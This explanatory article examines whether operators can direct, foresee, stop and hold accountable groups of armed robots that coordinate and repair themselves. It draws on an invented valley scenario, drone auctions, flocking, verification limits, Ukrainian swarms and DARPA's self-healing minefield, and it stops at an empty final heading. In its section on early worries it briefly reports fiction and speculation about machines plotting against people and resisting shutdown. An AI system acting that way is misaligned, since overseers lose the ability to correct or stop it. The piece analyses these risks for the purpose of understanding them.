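# Whether Humans Could Control Military Robots That Cooperate and Repair Themselves

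## What the question asks

Armed forces use robots for work ranging from reconnaissance and bomb disposal to attack. People still steer most of them from a distance, or at least approve each shot. But weapons that find and strike targets by themselves have existed for decades, and engineers are now building robots that coordinate with one another and recover from damage. If one group of armed robots could do all of this, could the people who launched it still control it? Nobody has settled the question, partly because "control" means several different things.

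An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose an army puts twenty armed ground robots into a valley and orders them to keep vehicles out for three days. Each carries a gun, cameras and a short-range radio. A robot that spots a truck sends the truck's position to the others, and the robot with the clearest line of fire shoots. When artillery destroys a robot, its neighbours spread out to cover the ground it was watching. A robot with a jammed gun can take a working one from a robot whose motor has burned out. The officer in charge is forty kilometres away and can reach the robots only while a relay aircraft is overhead, from six in the morning until noon.

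### Robots, groups and repair

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report funded by the US Office of Naval Research, defines a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. It defines a machine as autonomous if, once activated, it can operate in the real world without external control for extended periods, at least in some areas of operation. The valley robots meet both definitions. A land mine may be autonomous, but it is not a robot, because a switch that closes under weight does not amount to thinking.

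An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It need not be new or use artificial intelligence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, already searches, tracks and fires by itself. A drone whose remote pilot makes every targeting decision is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced it is. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the operator of an autonomous weapon gives up precise knowledge of which target it will strike, and when and where.

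The twenty valley robots are autonomous weapons even though a human limited their targets to vehicles in this valley during these three days. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) meets at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty of 1980. Under the group's draft of late 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a weapon does not stop being autonomous because a human set the parameters of its targets. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their chair told a United Nations committee. In a session that the United Nations transcribed that month, they distinguished attacks whose planners have themselves picked out a particular formation from attacks whose planners name only a class of targets and leave the system to determine which objects within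 it to attack. A system used in the second way counts as autonomous, and "vehicles in the valley" is a class. Robots ordered to destroy one armoured column that the staff had already identified might not count as autonomous.

A robot group is several robots that coordinate on a common task. Its operator is the person who gives it orders and watches it during a mission, in this case the officer forty kilometres away. Other people also shape what the robots do, including the commander who approved the plan and the engineers who wrote the software. People call the group a swarm when the operator steers it as a whole rather than steering each robot. In *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019), the arms-control researcher Maaike Verbruggen treats communication between the robots as the defining feature of a swarm, so twenty missiles that arrive at the same moment without exchanging messages are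 at most a "proto-swarm".

Self-repair means restoring function without human help, and the term covers several processes. A group can repair itself when the survivors spread out to close a gap, as the mines did by hopping in an American research programme called the Self-Healing Minefield. A single robot can adapt to its own damage, for example by steering differently after a track breaks. Robots can also mend or replace one another's parts, as with the borrowed gun. Verbruggen lists the ability of other units to take over when one fails among the main benefits of swarms.

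### Four abilities

Verbruggen uses "human control" to mean the extent of human influence on the outcome of a mission. This works as a general definition, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of influence, and an operator of the valley group, for example, may have plenty of one kind and none of another. It is more useful to split human control into four abilities: to direct the robots, to foresee what they will do, to stop them, and to trace their acts to a responsible person.

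Suppose that on the first morning the operator sees trucks gathering at the northern entrance. She orders the group to shift north, and it does so within ten minutes. That night, while the group is out of contact, shelling destroys two robots and the other eighteen rearrange themselves. One ends up overlooking a farm track, and before dawn it fires on a tractor. Every robot has followed its rules, but no single rule put a gun over the farm track. The position resulted from eighteen robots adjusting to one another. Engineers call this emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that arises from interactions and that nobody programmed into any single robot. The operator could direct the group, but she did not foresee what it would do.

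It is fair to ask whether she can say beforehand what kinds of things the robots may attack, where, and during which hours. If she had to predict each shot, every autonomous weapon would fail by definition, and we would learn nothing about groups in particular. She fails even the easier test in the tractor case, because the farm track lay outside the ground she thought the guns could reach. A group makes this test harder to pass, but single machines already make it difficult. Lin and colleagues point out that teams write robot software in millions of lines, that no member knows the whole program, and that parts of it can interact in ways nobody tested.

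On the second day the two armies agree on a ceasefire from two in the afternoon. The relay aircraft left at noon and will not return until six the next morning. The operator knows the robots will keep shooting at vehicles for those sixteen hours, and she cannot stop them. A permanent radio link would solve this problem, but it would not guarantee that she could always stop the group. Lin and colleagues cite the 2003 blackout, in which a fallen tree set off a chain of automatic shutdowns across the eastern United States and Canada, leaving people almost no time to intervene. They worry that armed systems could run through a fatal sequence at similar speed.

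On the third morning the aircraft is back. The group hits an ambulance, the operator sees it and sends a stop order, and every robot stops firing within seconds. Investigators then find that robot 12 fired, on a sighting by robot 5, in a sector it had taken over from robot 3, using a camera that came off robot 9. Although the operator could stop the group, and even if the logs record every event to the second, it can still be unclear which person should answer for the result. Lin and colleagues list candidates including the designers, the manufacturer, the procurement officer, the supervisor and the field commander. An army could stipulate that the commander answers for everything, but they think this may oversimplify matters, for instance where inadequate testing let a design fault through. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement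 with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, lists the erosion of accountability among the risks of all autonomous weapons. Self-repair complicates accountability further, because a robot that has swapped parts is no longer quite the machine that was inspected.

Some of these abilities can partly replace one another. An operator who can stop the robots at any moment has less need to predict what they will do, and one who has set tight limits in advance can accept a longer delay in stopping them. Tracing responsibility cannot replace the other abilities because it happens after the harm, though the prospect of blame may make people more careful beforehand.

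### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about autonomous weapons usually sort them by the human's place in the decision loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person initiates or approves the attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can call off the attack. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks without human involvement.

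These terms work well enough for one gun with one trigger, but it is hard to say which one applies to the valley group. The operator is on the loop from six until noon and out of it for the other eighteen hours. Even in the morning, a robot behind a ridge may miss her signal, in which case she is on the loop for nineteen robots and out of it for the twentieth.

The terms also concern the moment of attack, but much of what matters happens earlier. Suppose the army changes its rules so that the operator must approve every shot, which puts her in the loop. By the time a truck appears on her screen, the robots have already settled which of them goes where, which sightings to pass on and which gun to propose. She approves the last step of a process whose earlier steps she never saw. Verbruggen similarly notes that control involves more than whether a human or a machine pushes the button. An operator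 who makes the final decision may have lost track of the situation, or may accept the machine's recommendation without examining it. Such worries led to the demand for "meaningful human control", a standard whose exact content is disputed but which requires human involvement in the use of force to be more than nominal.

Two weapons under the same heading can also differ in how commanders and operators set them up. Verbruggen compares Aegis, a naval weapon system, with Patriot, a surface-to-air missile system. Commanders who use Aegis write a doctrine for each mission that limits what the system may do in given situations, and someone must insert a physical key before a missile can fire. Patriot operators choose among pre-programmed modes on a display. Verbruggen reports one reading in which Aegis therefore carries out the intent of the mission commander, and Patriot that of its designers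 and testers. This difference directly affects how far an operator can direct a weapon, but the loop terms leave it out. They are still useful shorthand for who approves an attack, but for a robot group one has to ask about each of the four abilities separately, and probably hour by hour.

### Early forms of the worry

The question appeared first in fiction. In *Second Variety*, the American writer Philip K. Dick (1953) imagined small bladed robots called "claws" that repair themselves, come out of underground factories in types their own side's soldiers have never seen, and eventually plot against both armies. The soldiers wear a wrist tab whose radiation disables any claw that comes near. The tab protects its wearer but gives him no control over what the claws do elsewhere, and they attack any soldier who loses his tab, whichever side he is on.

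In *March of the Machines* (1997), the cybernetics researcher Kevin Warwick feared that arms races would make military robots more and more autonomous. He also feared that machines which modified themselves towards a "will to survive" would resist attempts to switch them off. John Durant, reviewing the book for the *New Statesman*, objected that Warwick wrote about a chess computer as if it had motives.

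Lin and colleagues were concerned with more ordinary failures. They thought a malfunction, a programming error or enemy hacking could cause armed robots to escape human control, and that a kill switch built to prevent this would give the enemy another weakness to exploit. They expected hacking soon, but thought robots that manufacture other robots or evolve their way out of their programming were a long way off.

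The valley group fires on the tractor and breaks the ceasefire while following its orders, unlike the machines Dick and Warwick pictured, which turn on people. The question of control therefore arises even if robots have no aims of their own.

### Two answers

Some people regard control as a difficult but familiar engineering problem. Lin and colleagues call rigorous testing and gradual introduction a moral minimum, and they expect armies to grant autonomy step by step as confidence grows. They also discuss confining combat robots, at least at first, to zones of heavy fighting that civilians have presumably left. They would judge the robots against human soldiers, who also misidentify targets and who, unlike machines, act under fear and exhaustion. Lin and colleagues do not claim that tests catch everything; battlefields differ from test ranges, and users routinely find faults in software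 after its release. Limits are therefore very important to the engineering case, because if no robot can fire outside the valley or after the seventy-second hour, even an unforeseen error stays within those bounds.

Others think that the properties that make such robots useful also make them harder to control. Blackburn, Laird and Everett (2001), at a US Navy laboratory, made an early version of this argument in *Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Lessons Learned*, which gathered the experience of more than fifty specialists and added views of their own that they did not expect everyone to share. They argued that many simple cooperating robots are superior to one complex robot but harder to control. Operators want to predict what their robots will do, but an enemy who can also predict it can prepare a response, so robots need to be somewhat unpredictable to survive. And because radio links fail,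 the most useful robots will be those that demand least from humans. They did not present this as an argument against building such robots, but Verbruggen, who reached a similar conclusion eighteen years later, treated it as a warning. Swarms without a central planner cope best with disrupted communications but are also the least predictable, and cheap, simple units provide numbers but have poorer sensors and processing.

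The valley example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose the engineers add a rule that every robot goes inactive after two hours without contact. The rule would have kept the ceasefire, because the last contact was at noon and the robots would have stopped firing at two. But it would also leave the valley open for sixteen hours a day, and the army sent the robots there to keep it closed. An engineer can reply that commanders make choices like this about risk all the time, and that a longer interval or a second relay aircraft would make the choice easier. A doubter will say that commanders at war will always be under pressure to choose the longer interval.

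Testing raises a similar dispute. Each of the twenty robots may be working or lost, which gives 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sets of survivors, and nobody will test them all. If the robots are interchangeable, only the number of survivors matters, which leaves twenty-one cases to test. But swapped parts and uneven terrain make the robots less interchangeable with every day of the mission. The engineer's best reply is to put the limits into each robot separately, so that they hold whatever state the rest of the group is in. This works only if the limits survive damage and repair. A robot that must not fire outside the valley has to know where it is, and both Lin and colleagues and Blackburn and colleagues warn against relying on satellite positioning for that.

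## How armed robots cooperate without an operator

For eighteen hours a day, nobody can tell the valley robots which of them should watch which road, so they have to divide the work themselves. The method their engineers chose for this affects how much of the result the officer could have predicted at noon. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) distinguishes four methods, and Verbruggen uses the same four.

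### Four ways to organise a group

Under central control, a single planner collects every robot's reports and gives each robot a task. The planner might be a computer in the relay aircraft or on one of the robots. Because it has all the information, it can find a good plan quickly, and staff officers can work out beforehand what it will do with a given set of reports. But it needs a lot of bandwidth and computing power, its orders take time to reach the robots, and if the enemy destroys it, the whole group loses coordination at once.

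A hierarchy puts layers between the planner and the robots. The valley group could form four squads of five, in which one robot receives a general task such as "cover the northern road" and divides it among the other four. Fewer messages then have to reach the planner, and the loss of a squad commander leaves four robots without direction instead of nineteen. Verbruggen still counts this as a centralised design, because the tasks come from above.

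In coordination by consensus, the robots divide the work without a planner by exchanging messages until they agree, for example through voting or an auction. The method keeps working if any one robot fails, and Scharre thinks it suits groups whose members have only low-bandwidth radio links to one another. However, each robot relies on local information, which may be out of date.

In emergent coordination, the robots need not send messages. Each reacts to what its neighbours are doing, as birds in a flock do, or to changes that others have made in the surroundings, as termites do when they build. A jammer cannot break up a group that coordinates by sight. Scharre compares such groups to the Allied paratroopers scattered over Normandy on D-Day. The scattering wrecked their detailed plans, but it left small parties following simple instructions all around the Germans, who found them nearly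 impossible to counter. The drawback of emergent coordination is that people may not be able to predict what a particular robot will do.

The four are hard to rank by speed, which can mean how soon a group settles on a plan or how soon it reacts to something new. A central planner usually finds an acceptable plan sooner, whereas ants need many trips to converge on the shortest route to food. But a robot that must report a new truck and wait for orders reacts later than one that may act on its own sighting. The four are easier to rank by robustness and predictability, and the more robust ones are mostly less predictable. Verbruggen warns of this in swarms without a central planner, which no enemy can cripple or hijack with a single attack.

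Armies can mix the methods. Scharre suggests that the best group would use bandwidth when it is available and fall back on decentralised decisions when it is not. In the valley, this would mean central planning while the aircraft is overhead and neighbour-to-neighbour rules after noon. The group would then work differently at night from the way the officer sees it work in the morning.

### An auction among three drones

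A group of robots can agree without a commander by holding an auction. For example, three drones, A, B and C, face three targets, and each drone's bid for a target is its distance from that target in kilometres.

| Drone | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The lowest remaining bid wins each round. A's bid of 2 is the lowest of the nine, so A takes target 1, and both drop out of the auction. C's bid of 3 is the lowest of the remaining four, so C takes target 3. That leaves B with target 2, at 4 kilometres. If all three drones have the same nine bids, each can apply the rule by itself and get the same answer.

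Before the bidding, people listed the three targets or wrote the description the drones' cameras used to find them. People also decided that bids should measure distance rather than, say, the number of bystanders, that the lowest bid should win, and that each target should get one drone. The rule settled only which drone went to which target. That assignment hardly matters when three identical drones attack three tanks in an open field, but it matters more if drone B carries the largest bomb and target 2 stands beside a house.

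The rule the drones follow can change which drone goes to which target. If a hill forces B to fly 8 kilometres to target 2, the lowest-bid rule still sends it there, and the three drones fly 13 kilometres in total. A rule that minimised the total distance would send A to target 2 and B to target 1, for a total of 11 kilometres. An officer who knows every position but not the rule therefore cannot predict which drone will strike target 1.

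Scharre mentions changing the robots' preferences as one way to steer a group, but a preference can have less effect than the operator expects. If she adds 4 kilometres to every bid for target 1 in the original table because there are civilians nearby, C now wins target 3 in the first round and B wins target 2 in the second. A still gets target 1 because the rule assigns every target on the list, so she has to take target 1 off the list to spare it.

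The auction also depends on the messages getting through. If A's bids never reach B, A and C still compute the original result, but B has only six bids to compare, its own and C's. Among those, B's 3 for target 1 ties with C's 3 for target 3, so B calculates that both bids win. Although all three drones have applied the rule correctly, A and B both fly to target 1 and no drone attacks target 2.

### Flocking and emergent behaviour

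Flocking software usually has three rules, which every drone applies many times a minute to the neighbours it can see. The drone steers away from any neighbour that is too close, turns towards the neighbours' average heading, and moves towards their average position. The first rule prevents collisions, the second keeps the drones flying the same way, and the third keeps them together. None of the rules specifies the flock's shape or where it should go.

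The heading rule shows how group behaviour arises. Three drones, A, B and C, fly in a row on headings of 0, 30 and 60 degrees. B, in the middle, sees both of the others, while A and C see only B. At each step, every drone takes the average of its own heading and the headings it sees. After one step they fly at 15, 30 and 45 degrees, after two steps at 22.5, 30 and 37.5, and soon all three are very close to 30. They converge on this common course although nobody ordered it and no drone has a rule specifying it.

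Timing can change the outcome even when the drones, the rules and the starting positions are the same. If haze comes between B and C before the first step, A and B settle at 15 degrees while C flies on at 60. If the haze comes one step later, A and B settle at 22.5 degrees and C stays at 45.

The effects of a fault in one drone can also spread to others. If C's steering jams at 60 degrees, B includes that heading in its average at every step, A follows B, and both gradually turn to 60 degrees. A mechanic who tested A and B would find no fault, because both are working correctly.

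In *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, Hälterlein (2025) traces how military planners took up such ideas from complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts. He argues that robot swarms modelled on animals inherit the risks of natural swarms as well as their advantages. Complexity researchers hold that nobody can simply predict such a system from its past behaviour. Some of them, including Stuart Kauffman, still expect it to follow probabilistic laws. An operator might then know that a flock will almost always hold together, but not where a given drone will be at a given time. Whether that is enough foresight depends on what is within the drone's range at the time.

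### What tests and proofs can establish

The lost bid and the jammed steering show why testing each robot separately does not validate the group. The double attack comes from the way the drones interact, so nobody will find it by examining them one at a time. Testers could examine the whole group instead, but it has too many states to test them all. There are about a million possible sets of survivors in the valley, and if each surviving robot can be moving, watching or firing, the group has 4^20 joint states, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that simulated a thousand of them every second would need about 35 years to simulate them all once. That count ignores timing, and twenty messages can arrive in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders.

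Randomness also makes testing harder. Many designs break ties at random or send radio messages at random moments, so a test that succeeds once may fail the next time. It takes about 3,000 independent runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand, and that result holds only for conditions like those tested. Verbruggen reported in 2019 that most swarm tests took place in simulations or laboratories, and that the few outdoor demonstrations assumed good communications and simplified either the surroundings or the swarm.

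Formal verification tries to replace test runs with a proof. Engineers write a mathematical model of the robots and state a property the model should have. They then either have a program search every state the model can reach or use a logical argument that covers all of them at once. In the auction, such a search would soon find the case where a missing message sends A and B to the same target.

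The engineers could then add a rule that a drone may attack a target only after every other drone has sent it a message giving that target up, and that a drone may never attack a target it has given up. This prevents two drones from attacking the same target. If A and B both attacked target 1, each would already have given it up to the other, so neither would have been allowed to attack. The argument holds for any number of drones, however many messages the radio loses.

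However, if enough messages are lost, no robot attacks the target. No exchange of messages can remove this problem entirely. Computer scientists call it the two generals problem, after two generals who must attack together but whose messengers may be captured. If an exchange guaranteed a joint attack whenever all messages arrived, and never let one general attack alone, the sender of the last message would have to attack without knowing whether it had arrived. The other general would then have to attack even if it had not, so the last message would be unnecessary. The same reasoning removes every earlier message, and the generals cannot coordinate without messages, so no such exchange can exist.

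Engineers can make such failures rare. Even if the radio loses 90 per cent of messages, a drone that sends a message 44 times has about a 99 per cent chance of getting it through. But this holds only if each loss is independent, and a jammer may block all 44.

It is therefore easier to prove that robots will never do a certain thing than that they will always get something done. This helps with control, but is less useful to an army that needs the valley closed. An exhaustive search has to cover the same trillion states as testing does, though again far fewer if the robots are interchangeable. Proofs that cover every group size exist for particular rules, such as the one above, but computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no general method can determine for every design whether a rule holds at every group size. A proof also covers only the model. The argument about double attacks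 holds only if nobody forges messages and the drones recognise the targets. If A's camera misidentifies a tractor as target 1, A will attack the tractor even though the proof is correct.

Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could*, define a swarm by this kind of agreement. They argue that artificial intelligence can make each drone cleverer, but the drones act as one only if they keep agreeing on a shared picture of the situation. Engineers who run large data centres understand the necessary software well, but research on using it over wireless links between moving machines is only beginning to emerge. As of August 2025, Bates and Quick had not seen a true swarm anywhere. They do not count a hundred drones controlled by one person, or drones that follow a leader. Bates runs a company that licenses software of the kind they recommend, so she has an interest in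 a strict definition.

### Groups in combat

Some weapons in service cooperate only in that they avoid attacking the same target twice. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an article from *The Economist* in *The Straits Times*, gives the example of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that entered service more than twenty years ago. When a crew fires several, the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on. The Russian V2U drone works similarly, with wing colours marking the order. Because people set the ranking beforehand, these weapons need little coordination with each other.

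Pasika is a Ukrainian system for small attack drones. Its maker is Sine Engineering, a Lviv company that specialises in navigation without satellites, according to Culverwell (2026), in *Ukraine's Sine Engineering launches joint defense tech initiative with Finland*. The drones find their own way to an area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until an operator orders them to strike targets the operator has identified. One Ukrainian operator told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones to stop. On this description, Pasika is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because a person chooses what the drones attack, even though the drones coordinate their own flight.

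The Ukrainian company Swarmer leaves more decisions to its drones. Its usual group has one scout and two bombers. The scout identifies the target and plots a route, and the bombers determine exactly when to release their munitions, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. DroneXL (2025) adds that the drones also decide which of them will bomb.

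The operator's role is less clear. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said that the operator marks out a search area and commands the drones to attack once they have located the target. This could mean that the operator gives the order in advance, in which case the group is an autonomous weapon, or that the operator gives it after seeing the target. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that the company says humans approve strikes, which supports the second reading. The Straits Times also supports it, reporting that the operator uses the scout to find the target.

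The groups are still small. A Ukrainian officer told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that his unit normally used three drones, that others had used up to eight, and that tests had reached 25. A mission took three people instead of nine. Firstpost reported that Ukrainian forces had used the swarm software in more than a hundred missions by September 2025. Swarmer later claimed more than 100,000 combat missions with its software, but some of those may not have involved several drones coordinating.

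Swarms are hard to enlarge partly because the drones have to exchange data with one another. Three drones form 3 pairs, 25 form 300, and 100 form 4,950. Early versions of Swarmer's software shared too much data between drones, according to Firstpost, and some Ukrainian analysts think that mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because of the radio networks. Handling failures is another obstacle. In an interview for 24 Kanal's *Рои дронов*, published in 2026, Kupriienko said that a pilot can step in when something goes wrong with one drone, but no operator can rescue twenty, so the engineers must plan beforehand for failed munitions, lost links and lost navigation. Swarmer's drones also don't fly in formation, which he says helps people keep track of a group but is of no use to computers. This may be efficient, but it also makes it harder for a person watching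 to see what the group is doing.

In Gaza in 2021, Israeli forces used what The Economist calls the first combat drone swarm to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets. How the drones communicated with one another is unclear, so they may have divided the search among themselves or flown routes that a person or a central computer had assigned.

Experts also disagree about whether anyone has used a swarm in war. The analysts whom DroneXL cites regard Swarmer's missions as the first documented routine use. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank, says that swarms have not been used "on any meaningful scale" in Ukraine and describes current technology as one operator running several platforms. In *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*, Rozouvan quotes Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's chief of electronic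 and cyber warfare, as saying in July 2026 that swarming software exists but "is not combat proven yet". Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a swarm. Pavlenko means drones that coordinate a strike without operator involvement, which excludes a group whose operator approves each strike.

Most of the coordination now in use is modest. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes a Ukrainian unit in which one pilot runs a whole bombing raid, and a Russian arms-industry source cited by the Institute for the Study of War claimed that Russian operators can switch between several drones while the rest cruise. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds* reports that, for interceptor drones, central control of several drones is closer to deployment than coordination between the drones themselves. Swarmer's group goes further, because its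 drones decide which of them bombs and when, but it has only two bombers. Either can attack alone, either can go first, or both can attack together, so an operator can think through all five possibilities before launch. In a group of 25 with one scout and 24 bombers, the bombers could attack one after another in about 6 × 10^23 different orders.

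## How robots repair themselves and their group

Suppose that each drone in the auction carries two bombs, and that the enemy shoots down drone B just after the bidding, while A and C are still near their starting points. Target 2, which had gone to B, needs a new attacker. A's bid for it was 5 kilometres and C's was 6, so the lowest-bid rule gives it to A, which now has two targets. The group has repaired itself without a new human decision. Even if an officer had been content to let B attack target 2 because B carried the smallest bombs, the rule would still give the target to A.

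Reassigning a task is the easiest way to compensate for a loss, because it requires only software and a surviving robot that can still do the job. Like every other kind of self-repair, it depends on first detecting the fault, and a mistake in detection carries over into the repair.

### Detecting a failure

A group usually detects that a robot is lost when its messages stop. Each robot sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and its neighbours treat it as lost when they miss several in a row. Engineers have to decide how many misses count as a loss. Suppose the valley robots send one heartbeat a minute and the radio loses one in ten at random. If the engineers choose three misses, the group will wrongly treat a healthy robot as lost about 19 times during the eighteen hours without contact. If they choose six, this happens about once in fifty nights, but a sector whose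 robot really is gone stays unwatched for six minutes instead of three.

Neither figure holds when radios are jammed. If a jammer blocks every radio for six minutes, each robot will conclude that the other nineteen are gone. If the rule is to cover whatever the missing robots were watching, each of the twenty will set off to guard the whole valley. Even without jamming, missing heartbeats are ambiguous, because a robot that someone has deliberately switched off doesn't send them either.

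Robots can detect failures in one another by sight instead of by radio. In *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (2009), Anders Christensen, Rehan O'Grady and Marco Dorigo had small wheeled robots flash their lights in step, as some fireflies do, and treat any robot that stopped flashing as failed. This method avoids radio jamming, but it needs a clear line of sight and can miss faults that don't stop the flashing, such as a broken gun.

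A robot finds its own faults by comparing what its parts should be doing with what its sensors measure. If its wheels have turned far enough to travel two metres but it has moved only ten centimetres, the cause could be a broken axle, deep mud or a bad sensor, and each needs a different response. A robot that diagnoses a broken axle when it is stuck in mud may stop using a working drive.

Partial failures can do more harm than total ones. Alan Winfield and Julien Nembrini's *Safety in Numbers* (2006) examines how robots could fail in a swarm whose members had to stay in radio contact while moving towards a beacon. A robot that lost all power did little harm, because the others treated it as an obstacle and drove round it. But if a robot's motors failed while its radio still worked, the others counted it as a neighbour and kept turning back to stay in contact, so one immobile robot could hold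 the whole swarm in place. An operator's status display would show every robot responding but the swarm making no progress.

Larger groups are more likely to include a robot that has partly failed. If each robot has a 2 per cent chance of partly failing during a mission, at least one does so in about a third of missions with twenty robots and in 87 per cent of missions with a hundred. Jan Dyre Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, deliberately introduced failures into a swarm and combined the trials with reliability models. They found that with partial failures, overall reliability fell as the swarm grew. Adding robots therefore doesn't necessarily make a group more reliable. The group also needs a way to recognise a partly failed robot and leave it behind.

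### The minefield that closed its own gaps

The most complete military attempt at a group that closes its own gaps was the Self-Healing Minefield, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded from 2000 to 2003. Armies often mix antipersonnel mines with antitank mines to slow enemy soldiers who try to clear a path for their tanks. According to DARPA's *Fact File* (2003), the programme aimed to cause the same delay without the antipersonnel mines. If the enemy cleared a lane, the remaining antitank mines would move into it. Tom Altshuler, who had run the programme, said in *Mobile Minefield*, a 2003 news item, that the field behaved "more like a fluid" than a static obstacle.

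The mines were designed to lie on the surface and communicate through small radios and acoustic sensors. They determined their relative positions and kept a common clock without satellite navigation. When they detected a breach, each mine calculated its own response, and some fired small rockets to hop into the cleared lane. Each mine could fire eight rockets independently. *Self-healing minefield* (2004), a paper on the programme, reports that it went from concept to prototype in about 21 months and to a demonstration with 100 units in about 33. The demonstration took place at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, in April 2003.

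A National Research Council committee assessed the work at an early stage in *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001). A test device carrying 2.27 kilograms had flown 6 to 7.5 metres, but the goal was a mine that could cover hundreds of metres in several jumps. A simulation of a single battle had given favourable results. The committee still wanted evidence that the mines could jump repeatedly, including in woods, shrubs and mud, and react fast enough to matter. It also asked what would happen if an enemy jammed their messages or sent false ones. An enemy who faked a breach at one end of the minefield might draw mines away from the other.

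The 2003 demonstration answered some of this by showing that a network of about a hundred units could stay connected, keep time and map itself. This was a real advance in three years, but the network was working on an American army post, where no opponent was trying to break it.

Even a self-healing minefield that worked perfectly would eventually run out of mines. *The self-healing, self-hopping landmine*, in The Register, quotes DARPA's claim that nobody could keep a breach open, so the enemy would have to attack repeatedly or clear a wide area until the nearby mines were used up. Hopping only moves the surviving mines, and the rockets that power it also run out. If an enemy destroys ten mines in each of three breaches, a field of a hundred has seventy left to cover the same ground.

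The hops make it harder to know where the mines are. The Register reported hops of up to 30 metres, so a mine that made eight such hops in the same direction, one for each of its rockets, would end up 240 metres from where it first landed. A fence or map made on the first day could then be wrong. The mines' own map would help only in part, because it recorded their positions relative to one another. If the mines measured only distances, someone would need to know the locations of at least three of them, not all in one line, to place the pattern on an ordinary map.

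Before laying such a field, people would choose its location and the types of vehicle it should attack. The National Research Council also listed the mines as self-destructing or self-deactivating, so the field could end without an order. The mines did not need anyone's approval to hop into a breach. The Council describes no command for use during a breach, such as an order to hold still or to let a friendly column through, though the prototypes may have had such controls. It does describe such commands for another proposed antitank weapon, which could not have fired until an operator enabled it. Marissa Vitagliano of the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation told The Register that her organisation favoured alternatives to existing mines as long as they had "a man in the loop" and were under control.

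In 2003 DARPA considered the programme ready to transfer to the Army. The Army merged it with two other projects into the Intelligent Munitions System, according to Human Rights Watch's *Development and Production of New Landmines* (2005). Research and development for the three projects had cost $172 million from fiscal year 1999 to 2004, and the Pentagon had requested $1.3 billion for the combined system up to 2011. The system could run under an operator's control or autonomously. Plans also included a way to switch the munitions off to let friendly forces pass, then on again.

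Human Rights Watch thought that "autonomous mode" meant that the victim would set off the munition, which the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits for antipersonnel mines. It pointed to a similar feature in Spider, a related system of hand-laid munitions. Spider's operator could let the munitions detonate without a command and could take back control at any time. The Pentagon had told Congress in 2001 that the service chiefs considered a version without this feature inadequate for combat and against enemy electronic countermeasures. But those countermeasures may also prevent an operator who depends on a radio link from taking back control.

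The Army later renamed the combined system Scorpion, and no hopping mine is known to have entered service. A later project to replace the Gator, an air-dropped mine, kept the networking but not the idea of mines that rearrange themselves without human approval. The U.S. Army's *A Frank and Open Forum with Industry Yields New Insights* describes munitions that must communicate with one another and with an operator's control station. Army policy at the time allowed antipersonnel mines only in systems with a human in the loop.

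### Replacing a commander or a relay

Some robots are harder to replace than a mine because others depend on them for tasks or messages. Suppose the valley group works in squads of five and shelling destroys a squad commander. The other four stop receiving its heartbeats, each announces its own number, and the one with the highest number takes over. This takes seconds and works well if all four can receive one another's messages.

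If a hill cuts off two robots in a squad of five from the other three, each group may choose its own commander. Engineers prevent this with a majority rule. A robot may command only while at least three of the original five accept it, and each robot accepts only one commander at a time. Five robots cannot form two separate groups of three, so the squad never has more than one commander. However, if the enemy destroys three robots, the two survivors cannot form a majority, and the squad has no commander until somebody changes the rule or adds robots. If the software is allowed to lower the required number by itself, both parts of a divided squad may lower it and choose separate commanders.

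A new commander also needs the latest orders. Suppose the operator tells the old commander at 11.58 to keep guns away from the farm track, and a shell destroys that robot at 11.59, before it has passed the order on. Its successor then follows the plan from 11.57, which doesn't include the new order. To avoid this, the software can wait until three of the five robots have stored an order before reporting it as accepted. Any later majority of three then includes at least one robot that has the order. The operator may wait longer for confirmation, but once it comes, she knows the order will survive the loss of any two robots.

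Radio networks repair themselves in a similar way. If robot 4 reaches robot 9 through robot 7 and robot 7 stops responding, robot 4 looks for another neighbour that can pass the message on. DARPA wanted military networks that degrade "softly under attack", so that service becomes slower or more limited but a critical minimum remains. This kind of repair can strengthen human control, because an order can reach a robot behind a ridge by a route that nobody planned. But if robot 7 was the only robot within range of both halves of the group, routing software can't reconnect them. Another robot has to leave its own task, such as watching a road, and drive to the gap.

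Electing a new commander and re-routing messages are established techniques that companies use every day in data centres and wireless networks. Robots in combat use them much less. Swarmer's group in Ukraine can attack with either of its two bombers, so losing one need not end the mission. Large armed groups that reorganise themselves after heavy losses have so far appeared only in simulations and demonstrations.

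### Adapting to damage

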